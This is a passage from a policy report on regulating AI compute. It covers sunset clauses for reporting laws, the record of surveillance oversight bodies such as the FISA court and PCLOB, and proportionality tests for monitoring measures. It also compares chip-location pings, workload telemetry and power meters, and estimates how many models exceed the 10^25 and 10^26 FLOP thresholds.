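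That bill is in some doubt because of disputes over the Iran war and military spending, and leaders may combine it with a funding bill due by 11 December (Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026)). The Chip Security Act depends on the same bill, so Congress could create a duty to monitor chips and revive a lapsed surveillance power in one vote.

### A sunset for a compute-reporting law

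None of the compute-reporting duties now in force in the EU, California or the United States has an expiry date, and the committee's version of the Chip Security Act apparently has none either. Most of the Defense Production Act, the basis for Executive Order 14110, was due to expire in September 2025, including the reporting power. But Congress has renewed the act many times since 1950 and could have done so again without discussing AI, so an expiry date works better when it applies to one specific duty.

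For a law that requires developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the sunset could work as follows:

1. The duty expires two years after the first reports are due. Six months would suit the pace of AI better, but the regulator would have too few reports to learn from, and Congress would probably pass one short extension after another. The regulator can still review the threshold every year.
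2. An independent body with access to the reports publishes an evaluation of their results and cost six months before the deadline, when it would have 18 months of evidence.
3. Renewal requires its own bill and a fresh, dated assessment of the danger. Congress may grant one extension of up to 60 days to finish the debate.
4. At expiry, developers stop filing reports. The regulator may finish an open inquiry into a named developer within 90 days, after which it needs a court order.
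5. The regulator deletes stored reports within six months, except those that a court needs. Any copies it has given to other agencies go too.
6. No official may reimpose the duty under another law or an emergency power.

The last rule addresses attempts to replace lapsed laws with executive action. America's main export-control statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers until Congress passed a new statute in 2018. A week before Section 702 lapsed, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

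The second and third rules are weaker than they look because a later Congress can override them, as Australia's parliament did when it extended ASIO's powers before the review. Members would at least have to do so openly. If the two years end in the spring of an odd-numbered year, Congress will not be making the decision in the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress.

Workload telemetry is more intrusive, so it should have a shorter term, perhaps one year. Under either term, the legislature could still relax the duty earlier if the evidence of danger weakened.

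### Whether a lapse would endanger the public

Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told McDaniel that the lapse of Section 702 was clearly not a "horrific risk". He still thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could remove by passing an extension. The same argument applies to compute reporting, because a quarrel over an unrelated appointment could cause the duty to report to lapse just as a developer began training an unusually dangerous model.

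Homeland Security Newswire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) argues that the agencies can still go to a court about any urgent target. That is reasonable when they already know who the target is, but Section 702 also helps them find people they do not know about. Clayton's testimony is good evidence that a transition clause can prevent a sudden gap in collection. Because collection never stopped, it is hardly any evidence about what would happen without the power.

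A brief lapse in compute reporting would probably do little harm. Frontier training runs take months, and if developers file every quarter, a six-week gap delays one round of reports at most. The government could ask for voluntary reports in the meantime, though a reckless developer would be least likely to agree. A long lapse is more worrying, and a temporary deadlock can become permanent, as it did for the powers that expired in 2020.

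A longer transition would reduce this danger but weaken the deadline. Section 702's orders gave Congress nine months after expiry, and Congress has let almost six pass without a decision. The 90 days proposed here would cover only open inquiries, so members would stop receiving new reports at once. Removing the expiry date would not guarantee continuous reporting either, because a later legislature can still repeal the duty.

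## How independent authorisation and review bodies have performed

Legislatures reconsider a surveillance power at most once every few years, so others have to check it in the meantime. The European surveillance judgments call for approval beforehand, supervision while the surveillance continues, and a remedy for anyone officials have wronged. Bodies that do these jobs in several countries have uncovered serious failures, but they rely heavily on what the agencies they oversee tell them. In the United States, a president can also disable one of them by dismissing its members.

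### Approval beforehand

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has 11 federal judges, whom the Chief Justice selects for terms of up to seven years. They approve national-security wiretaps of individual suspects and, once a year, the rules for collection under Section 702. They sit in secret and usually hear only the government's side, although they can appoint outside advisers.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, which gave it a reputation as a rubber stamp. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts has had to publish fuller figures since 2015. Its figures for 2025, reproduced in a Justice Department report, show that the court received 257 proposed applications, of which it granted 157, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright. The court therefore refused 1.2 per cent outright, but changed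 or refused at least part of 39 per cent. The department's own count, which covers final applications for electronic surveillance, shows eight modifications. Much of the difference arises because officials often rewrite a draft after the court's lawyers object to it.

A refusal rate doesn't measure how strict judges are. Judges will refuse 1 per cent of applications if 1 per cent are unlawful and they catch them all, but also if 20 per cent are unlawful and they catch only one in twenty of those. Reviewers have to compare approved applications with the underlying case files to tell whether a low refusal rate reflects careful applicants or deferential judges.

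In 2020, the Justice Department's inspector general found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all 25 wiretap applications he examined, and the FBI could not find the supporting files for four more. The department later concluded that only two of the errors were material, so the applications may have been more reliable than they first appeared, but the judges who approved them had no way of knowing that at the time.

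Britain's Judicial Commissioners are current or former senior judges who must approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister has signed them. This requirement corrects the main fault that the Strasbourg court found in *Big Brother Watch*. The commissioners have their own inspectors and a panel of technology advisers, and they refuse very few warrants.

In 2019, MI5 admitted to the commissioners who approve its warrants that it had stored intercepted material for years without proper controls on copying and deletion. The commissioners had approved warrants based on incorrect assurances. A judge who approves a compute regulator's search rules could be similarly misled about what happens to the telemetry after it is collected.

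A three-member Dutch committee, the TIB, makes binding decisions on whether a minister's permission for hacking or interception is lawful. It rejected a few per cent of requests in its early years. Its technical expert, Bert Hubert, resigned in 2022 over a bill that replaced some of the TIB's approvals with supervision during an operation. The government argued that foreign hackers change servers faster than the TIB could consider new requests. Parliament passed the bill, which took effect in 2024. A compute regulator could make the same argument whenever developers changed how they trained models. The argument would be more convincing for adjusting a search pattern than for opening a named customer's file.

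Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, reviews ministers' authorisations for some activities of the country's intelligence agencies. He publishes his reasons with the secrets removed. Because he handles so few cases each year, outsiders can learn more from those reasons than from his refusal rate. A tribunal that approved compute monitoring could publish its decisions in the same form.

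### Supervision and remedies

A second Dutch body, the CTIVD, inspects the intelligence services while they work and has a separate department for complaints. In 2022, the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom complained that the services were keeping large datasets beyond the legal limit by declaring all of their contents relevant. The complaints department upheld the complaint and ordered the services to delete five datasets. The case is a useful precedent for compute because it concerned stored data about many people, most of whom could not have known that the services held it.

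Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints from people who suspect unlawful surveillance. Most of them have probably never been under surveillance, so a low success rate is as hard to interpret as a low refusal rate. The tribunal did not rule against the intelligence agencies until 2015, about 15 years after its creation, but it has since become more willing to find fault. In 2023 it held that MI5 had broken the law through the storage failures and that the Home Office had not adequately enquired into them. In 2024 it ordered Northern Ireland's police to pay £4,000 each to two journalists after unlawful surveillance meant to identify their source.

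American law makes it easier for companies than for users to challenge surveillance. A company that receives a Section 702 order can challenge it, and the surveillance court has 30 days to decide, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Users rarely get a hearing because they must first prove that the government collected their messages. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by lawyers and journalists for that reason in 2013.

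### The Oversight Board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), whose 2014 report tested the NSA's claims about telephone records, needs three of its five members for a quorum. On 21 January 2025, a White House official told Democratic members Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten to resign within two days or lose their posts (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). Both refused, and the administration dismissed them. A third Democrat left too, so the board had only one member, the Republican Beth Williams, and no quorum.

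LeBlanc and Felten sued. In May 2025, a district judge held that Congress had created an independent board whose members the president could remove only for good cause, and ordered LeBlanc and Felten reinstated. An appeals court suspended the order on 1 July because the statute did not clearly limit the president's power to dismiss board members. It then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission.

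In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for the president, holding that Congress may not protect officers of agencies with significant executive power from dismissal (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal*). In November, the DC Circuit was considering dismissals from two boards in light of that ruling (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). PCLOB's former members argued that Congress had shown it wanted an independent board when it moved PCLOB out of the president's executive office and deleted a key clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The DC Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December.

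Felten and LeBlanc can argue, as the trade commissioner could not, that PCLOB only investigates and advises and cannot punish anyone or give orders to an agency. They still have to persuade the judges that the statute implicitly protects them from removal. Even a victory would not by itself restore the quorum. Felten could not have served past January 2026, so only LeBlanc could return, and the board would then have two members, him and Williams.

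The board has kept working under a policy it adopted in October 2024, while it still had a quorum. The policy lets staff publish reports as long as one member remains, as Williams has pointed out in its defence. In April 2026, the staff published a report on Section 702, concluding that the power was valuable and that compliance had improved. They also warned that the fall in FBI searches for Americans could mean missed threats, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

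Civil-liberties groups dismissed the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's report on Section 702 as the work of one member. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) praised it as a good explanation of how recent reforms were working. The report's facts may well be sound, because the board's staff specialise in this work and have access to classified material. But no other member could dissent, as two did from the 2014 report on telephone records, so readers had less help finding its weak points.

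### The surveillance court's unpublished opinion

A president cannot dismiss the surveillance court's judges, who hold their federal judgeships for life. Officials can still withhold information from the court or keep its criticism secret.

Since 2024, the law has required FBI agents to obtain approval and record a reason before searching Section 702 data for an American's messages. One FBI tool let agents narrow the results of an existing search to messages involving a particular person. In February 2025, the Justice Department told the court that the tool had run searches that the FBI had not properly counted. The FBI switched it off in March and later restored it with changes the department had approved, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*.

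On 17 March 2026, the court issued an opinion that reportedly found wider problems with such filters. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, drawing on WIRED and the New York Times, reports that analysts had used filters to reach Americans' messages without the required approvals, reasons and records. The court ordered changes to the filters but approved another year of collection. The Justice Department has reportedly appealed. The public knows about the opinion only from press reports and members of Congress, so the scale of the problem is unclear.

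The law gave the Director of National Intelligence and the attorney general until 13 September to declassify the opinion or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported later that month that they had missed the deadline. Two Democratic senators demanded the opinion in October, and on 24 November the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain it. Congress was meanwhile considering whether to renew Section 702, and most members had little idea what the court had found.

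The episode also casts doubt on official compliance figures. A government fact sheet issued eight days after the opinion put the FBI's compliance at 98.9 per cent and did not mention the court's criticism. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that auditors could not review searches that the agencies never logged, and that the yearly totals omitted them. If the FBI logged 1,000 searches and 11 broke the rules, its reported compliance rate would be 98.9 per cent. If agents also made 500 unlogged searches that all broke the rules, the true rate would be 66 per cent. FBI searches might also have fallen less since 2022 than reported.

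### What a compute review body would need

None of these bodies has supervised compute data. Their records show how certain powers and appointment rules have worked under pressure, but not whether a judge would understand software that looks for hidden training runs. The same weaknesses would probably still appear in a compute scheme, because its reviewers would also have to check secret searches of a large database.

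Technical staff would matter most at the start. The surveillance court learned about the FBI's filter when the Justice Department disclosed it, and a judge could not have known from the menu label that choosing a name ran a new search. A compute reviewer's engineers should test the regulator's software themselves, using invented customers. Many suitable engineers will have worked for the companies under review, so the body would need rules on shareholdings and moving between jobs.

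The reviewer also needs the raw logs, because monthly summaries written by the regulator would omit whatever the regulator had failed to record. The system should automatically log every search, filter and export in a form that the regulator's staff cannot alter, and send the reviewer a copy. The statute should define a search to include filtering a file down to one customer. Otherwise, an analyst could open the whole month's telemetry for a routine purpose, filter it by account number and avoid the approval required for a search by name.

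The power to order deletion should cover the regulator's own files and copies held by other agencies. A reviewer that can only recommend deletion may have to wait while the regulator argues that the data might be useful one day. The Dutch order shows that a complaints body can require deletion even when an intelligence service wants to keep the data.

After *Slaughter*, it is difficult in the United States to give a review board both the power to order a regulator to act and secure tenure for its members. A board that can give such orders is more likely to have "significant executive power", which would leave its members open to dismissal. A board that only gives advice has a better chance of keeping its members' protection, but officials can ignore its advice.

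Congress could avoid the problem by dividing the work. Judges with life tenure could approve searches by name and order deletion, while GAO could inspect the logs. GAO works for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head on his own. Under any arrangement, the law should let the remaining members keep working when seats fall vacant and require them to publish any disagreement.

Firms and users need different routes for complaints. A cloud provider or developer knows when it has received a demand and could use a 30-day challenge like the one in Section 702. A user usually doesn't know about the demand, so the review body should accept complaints without proof, as Britain's tribunal does, and check the logs itself. The body should be able to correct records as well as order their deletion, because a start-up could lose access to chips over a wrong entry about its owners.

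### Existing candidates

The EU AI Office has some of the necessary expertise, but it cannot serve as the independent check because it is part of the European Commission and does the monitoring itself when it enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Companies can challenge the Commission's fines in the EU courts, but that does not provide day-to-day supervision.

The European Data Protection Supervisor would be a better choice for part of the job. The European Parliament and the member states' governments jointly appoint the supervisor for a five-year term. The office hears complaints and can order EU institutions to erase personal data. It would need wider powers to deal with telemetry that concerns only a company and its machines.

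Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical staff that most surveillance reviewers lack, but it is part of the government's science and technology department, so it would be reviewing its own colleagues if that department ran the monitoring. Developers who now voluntarily let the institute test their models might also share less if it could later investigate them. The Judicial Commissioners are more independent and already inspect secret databases. Parliament could extend their powers to compute data and let them borrow engineers from the institute, provided those engineers had not worked on the monitoring.

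The US task force under Jay Clayton is the least suitable candidate for independent reviewer and should not take on the role, though it could usefully recommend a reviewer. It is a temporary body with a policy report to write, and Clayton, as Director of National Intelligence, oversees agencies that might want compute data. He is also one of the two officials responsible for the surveillance court's unpublished opinion.

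## Technical studies of monitoring measures and the search for the least intrusive one

Anyone who reviews a compute-monitoring scheme has to decide whether a milder measure would have been enough. Under the least-restrictive-means test, a harsher measure fails only if a milder one would serve the same aim about as well. If the milder one would work noticeably worse, the harsher measure passes this step, and the court then weighs its extra benefit against its extra intrusion. In *Bank Mellat* (2013), the UK Supreme Court asked whether the state could have used a less intrusive measure "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective".

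The result therefore depends heavily on the aim. Knowing where a chip is may be enough to catch a smuggler, but it hardly helps a regulator find an undeclared training run.

### How strictly courts compare measures

The EU Court of Justice applies the test strictly. In *Schecke*, it struck down the publication of farm-subsidy recipients' names because EU institutions had not considered less intrusive versions, such as naming only people who received large or frequent payments. A law requiring telemetry from every cloud provider could be struck down for the same reason if the legislature had not studied the alternatives.

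The European Court of Human Rights gives legislatures more discretion when they choose a general rule. *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013) concerned a British ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, which stopped an animal-rights group from broadcasting an advert about the treatment of primates. The group argued for a narrower ban that would exempt campaigners outside election periods. The court asked whether Parliament had stayed within its discretion in choosing a general rule and striking the balance it did, not simply whether a less restrictive rule was possible. It upheld the ban by nine votes to eight, largely because Parliament and the British courts had examined narrower bans closely and feared that wealthy groups would exploit any exceptions.

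A government could use this reasoning to defend a flat duty on every data centre above a certain size. But the case was about free speech, and the group could still advertise in newspapers and online, whereas a cloud customer could not opt out of compulsory telemetry. A legislature also could not rely on the judgment if it had never compared the measures.

### Location verification

The fullest comparison of methods for locating AI chips comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, in October 2026. The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Inspections by post or video, inventory software, satellite positioning and network mapping were not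 secure enough.

A ping-based check times a chip's reply to a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that the method is much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

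CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Feldgoise warned that pings have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

A court would compare intrusion as well as cost. Pings are also less intrusive than inspections, because a ping gives only a chip's rough position, while an inspector sees the whole site. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends an even less intrusive design, in which a chip's owner proves only that the chip is not in China.

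In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking duties in the pending Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could track the chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). When Nvidia announced its new rule for foreign cloud companies on 30 November, it said its tracking tool already covered more than 100,000 chips (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*).

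That announcement makes it hard to call location checks infeasible, but they may still be weak. The tool began as optional software that customers would install themselves, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for companies that refuse. Tavenner quotes an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, far more than the tool covers.

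Even an accurate location may not show who is using a chip or for what purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

American authorities already use a more targeted method, hiding trackers in shipments they consider at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This method affects far fewer owners but cannot reveal a diversion that nobody suspected. Among measures that could cover all exports, the ping is therefore probably the least intrusive way to find smuggled chips.

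### Workload classification

Finding an undeclared training run requires information about how customers use their chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts the data that cloud providers could use by how closely it describes a customer's work, from billing records to technical readings of the chips. Providers normally cannot inspect the customer's code and data.

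Billing records alone can rule out almost every customer as the source of a 10^26 FLOP run. A company that rents 10,000 chips for 60 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, can perform at most about 5 × 10^25 operations, so it cannot have completed such a run on those chips. Heim and colleagues consider these records very difficult for a customer to falsify.

A provider cannot tell from a customer's bill whether the computing was used for one large training run, many small ones, or a chatbot answering its users. To tell these apart, it would need software that classifies jobs from the technical readings. Heim and colleagues cite research in which such software distinguished AI workloads with 95 per cent accuracy. They doubt it would do as well in a working data centre, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They add that even a 5 per cent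 error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer.

In April 2026, Ansari found no systematic test of this software against customers who disguise their work, and no study of how often power readings raise false alarms. Researchers have since begun studying both. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings a second, such as power, temperature and memory use, from Nvidia chips running 162 different jobs. Their software identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other jobs.

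They then tested 20 families of disguise. Detection fell below 90 per cent for five of them, and accuracy on the hardest jobs ranged from 43 to 87 per cent. No test used more than eight chips at once, so the results may not hold for a frontier run. A company that owns its chips could also falsify the readings unless the hardware prevented it.

A meter outside the computer avoids the problem of false readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) placed a probe on the power supply of a single chip and separated training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether one meter could do this for a whole building. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use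 rises and falls regularly. A meter that takes two readings a second could detect this pattern.

In simulations, the meter detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Only one of the eight disguises tested worked well, hiding training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. But over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small experiments, the disguise also required roughly twice as much compute, or more, for the same result.

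These results are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. Other machines with a similar rhythm would cause false alarms. They also assumed that the hidden run used most of the site's computing power, so a run that used a tenth of the capacity of a very large site would be harder to find.

### Logged training checks

Classification cannot show whether a declared run followed the rules. Ansari summarises a method for checking this afterwards, which the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. While a model trains, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights and computes a short code, called a hash, that would change if anyone altered the snapshot. Inspectors later collect the hashes from a sample of chips. The developer gives them a record of how it trained the model, and they rerun parts of the training to see whether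 they get the same snapshots.

Inspectors can check a small sample of chips if the hidden run was large. If a fraction *f* of a country's chips took part in the run, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a run on 10 per cent of the chips, checking 44 gives a 99 per cent chance of finding one that took part. For a run on 1 per cent, inspectors would need to check 459.

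Rerunning the training exposes the developer's data and methods, so Shavit suggested doing it on a neutral set of computers that both sides trust. Later proposals would replace much of this with a guard processor sealed in beside each AI chip, which could confirm facts about a run without revealing the rest. Nvidia's H100 chip already has a protected mode that could support such proofs, but when Ansari wrote, that mode did not work across many chips at once, and a frontier run uses thousands. Ansari judges that both approaches still need research and development.

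A state does not have to choose a measure that nobody can yet build, so inspection of code or data does not fail the necessity test today just because logged checks would be less intrusive. If those checks become workable, a law that relies on open inspection would need a new justification, which is another reason to review such laws regularly.

### Measures that watch no compute

Governments can also learn about AI danger without monitoring chips. Besides requiring incident reports, California's 2025 law makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks that explain how they test for catastrophic risks and what they will do about them. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic danger. Independent audits can check whether a company follows its own framework.

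These measures work better than telemetry for learning how known developers manage risk, because power readings can't show whether a company has checked if its model could help someone make biological weapons. A regulator that cited poor safety practices as its reason for collecting telemetry would therefore fail the test. These measures work about as well as telemetry for learning from accidents, provided companies report accidents honestly.

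Frameworks and incident reports, like any reporting duty, cannot reveal a developer who hides. An auditor usually sees only what the company chooses to show. Ansari describes a proposed top level of auditing that includes short-notice visits and hardware tests, but its designers consider it not yet feasible.

Whistleblowers are the exception. If 50 people know about a secret run and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 64 per cent. Colleagues who share the same loyalties or fears don't decide independently, so the real figure could be far lower. No government should count on a report, but protecting whistleblowers requires no monitoring of anyone's computing.

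Published model weights are another source of evidence. Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* describes how the researcher Will Depue found traces of US-restricted Nvidia chips in the weights of six Chinese models. His method also correctly identified the hardware behind 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. It could show that restricted chips are getting past export controls, but only after a model has been trained and only if its weights are public.

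### Rating the measures

The maturity column mostly follows Ansari's ratings, updated with the studies published since April. The other ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Measure | Who is touched | What it reveals | How easily people evade it | Maturity | Can the state undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports | A few frontier developers | Plans and test results | Very easily, by staying silent | In use | Yes |
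| Provider billing totals | Large cloud customers | Chips and hours per customer | With difficulty, unless they split work between providers | Ready | Yes |
| Customer checks | Large cloud customers | Owners, key staff, stated purpose | Fairly easily, through shell companies | Near-term | Mostly, unless files leak |
| Ping-based location checks | Owners of exported chips | Rough position | By keeping a chip offline, which is itself suspicious | Near-term | Yes for software, hardly for hardware |
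| Outside power meter | Owners of large sites | Pattern of the whole site's work | At high cost, in simulations | Early research | Yes |
| Chip-level telemetry | Every customer above the job threshold | Type, size and timing of each job | Some disguises work | Ready where customers cooperate | Mostly, unless files leak |
| Logged training checks | Developers of large runs | Training data and methods, for sampled runs | With difficulty, if the chips are secure | Needs research | Hardly, if built into chips |
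| Inspection of code or data | Developers and perhaps their users | Content | By showing inspectors the wrong machines | Ready | No |
| Frameworks, audits and incident reports | Frontier developers | Safety practices and accidents | Easily, by leaving things out | Partly in use | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff who choose to speak | Whatever they report | By keeping projects small or staff loyal | In use in some places | Yes |

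Proposals pay too little attention to how easily a measure can be undone. A legislature can quickly end a reporting duty and order the regulator to delete the forms. A feature built into a chip lasts as long as the chip does, and a later government could use it for another purpose. Code inspection is the hardest to undo, because officials will still know any trade secrets they have read.

Reversibility also depends on whether a measure can interfere or only report. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting the bill, points out that the bill explicitly does not require mechanisms such as a kill switch. Ansari describes a harsher proposal in which a chip stops working if it cannot prove where it is. If that happened by mistake, it could stop a hospital's computers, whereas a mistaken report leads to a question for the owner.

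### Spot checks against continuous telemetry

Heim and colleagues criticised the American and European rules for lacking robust random checks on what developers report. Suppose a country requires developers to declare training runs above 10^26 FLOP and wants to detect undeclared ones. It has 60 computing clusters large enough for such a run, and one of them is hosting an undeclared run that lasts 90 days. The numbers are invented, except for the power meter's detection rates.

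Continuous telemetry would send the regulator readings on every large job from every provider. This comparison assumes that it would find the hidden run 90 per cent of the time. The simplest milder scheme combines developers' reports with random visits to 15 of the 60 clusters every 90 days. If a visit to the right cluster also succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the chance of finding the run is 22.5 per cent (a quarter of 90 per cent). Because this scheme is far less effective, it would not show that telemetry is more intrusive than necessary.

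But the regulator can choose its spot checks better. It could first ask providers for the total compute used by each of their largest customers. Suppose the totals show that in 40 of the clusters no customer had enough chips for a 10^26 run. The other 20 belong to companies that run popular AI services and need that many chips to answer their users. One of these companies could hide training among its ordinary work, and the totals would not reveal it.

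The regulator could put a power meter outside each of those 20 sites and record on three random days in every 90, without telling the company which ones. Kimpson and colleagues' detection rate against the best disguise is 87 per cent a day. If the days are independent, the chance of catching the run is therefore 1 − 0.13^3, or 99.8 per cent. If a disguise that works once always works, the chance is still 87 per cent. The meters would produce 240 day-long recordings a year and about one false alarm every four years. Recording every day would produce about seven false alarms a year.

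On these numbers, targeted spot checks serve the aim about as well as telemetry while exposing far fewer customers, so a strict court should reject continuous telemetry from every provider. This conclusion relies on simulated results and assumes that the hidden run uses most of a site. If the run used only a small part of a site, chip-level readings would probably detect it more reliably. Even then, the 20 companies could store those readings themselves and let the regulator examine only the randomly chosen days.

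A government that needed to stop a run in its first week would have a better case for continuous monitoring. With checks on three random days of a 90-day run, the first check falls about three weeks in on average, whereas telemetry might raise an alert within a day or two. The government would still have to explain what could go wrong that early in the run.

Both schemes would miss a data centre that the regulator does not know about. They could also miss a run split between several providers unless the providers' totals were combined. A government cannot use either gap to justify continuous telemetry unless the telemetry would close it.

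A legislature that had studied the spot checks and found them too weak could still defend telemetry before the European Court of Human Rights by citing *Animal Defenders*. Its defence would be stronger if it had first compared both systems in trials with staged hidden runs.

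## Measurements of whom a training-compute threshold catches

A compute threshold determines whose work a monitoring law covers. Supporters argue that a high threshold keeps monitoring targeted, because only a few rich companies can cross it and the state leaves everyone else alone. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a think tank's comments on an official draft, argues that policy should be proportional and narrow, and that thresholds help make it so. This argument is sound for a duty to file reports but much weaker for a scheme meant to find undeclared training runs, because officials may have to examine computing activity well below the threshold to find them.

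### The lines in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that a developer contesting the presumption must rely on what the model can do. The Commission can also designate other models.

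California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as the revoked US order and adds a revenue test. Every developer above the compute threshold must report safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. The heavier duties, which cover safety frameworks and risk summaries, apply only to developers whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two tests but exempts academic research at the state's universities.

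### The chips needed to cross each line

A training run needs *C* / (*r* × *t*) chips, where *C* is the run's total FLOP, *r* is the useful FLOP each chip performs per second and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. An Nvidia H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, roughly 40 per cent of its rated speed. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 useful FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP completed in 90 days therefore needs about 32,000 chips, and a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,200.

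Very few organisations can use 32,000 such chips for three months. The run would cost at least $100 million at Sastry and colleagues' 2024 rental price. The EU's threshold is much easier to reach, since 10^25 FLOP would cost about $10 million at the same price. A well-funded start-up could pay that.

Newer chips lower these numbers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, or an average of 2.5 H100s per TPU. If these TPUs run at the same share of their rated speed, a 10^26 run takes about 13,000 of them and a 10^25 run about 1,300.

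That quarter's shipments could support about 60 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. A few companies probably bought most of the chips, so the threshold still excludes nearly everyone. But Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so more organisations should be able to cross the threshold each year.

### How many models and companies are above the lines

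The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (about 10 to 80 across its low and high scenarios) and 235 by 2030 (61 to 528). The projections depend heavily on investment and on how many companies keep up with the leaders. They cover only notable models and do not count later versions of the same base model separately.

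By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the EU's training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. It thought another 22 were below the threshold but could not rule out that they exceeded it. The 33 models came from 12 developers, including OpenAI, Google, France's Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and one of those estimates, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, was speculative. Epoch AI thought training the model had probably taken between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so an outsider could not tell whether it crossed California's threshold. When developers publish too little to calculate compute directly, Epoch AI often infers it from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

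Nobody appears to have published an equally detailed count for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, and that a few organisations increasingly dominate the frontier.

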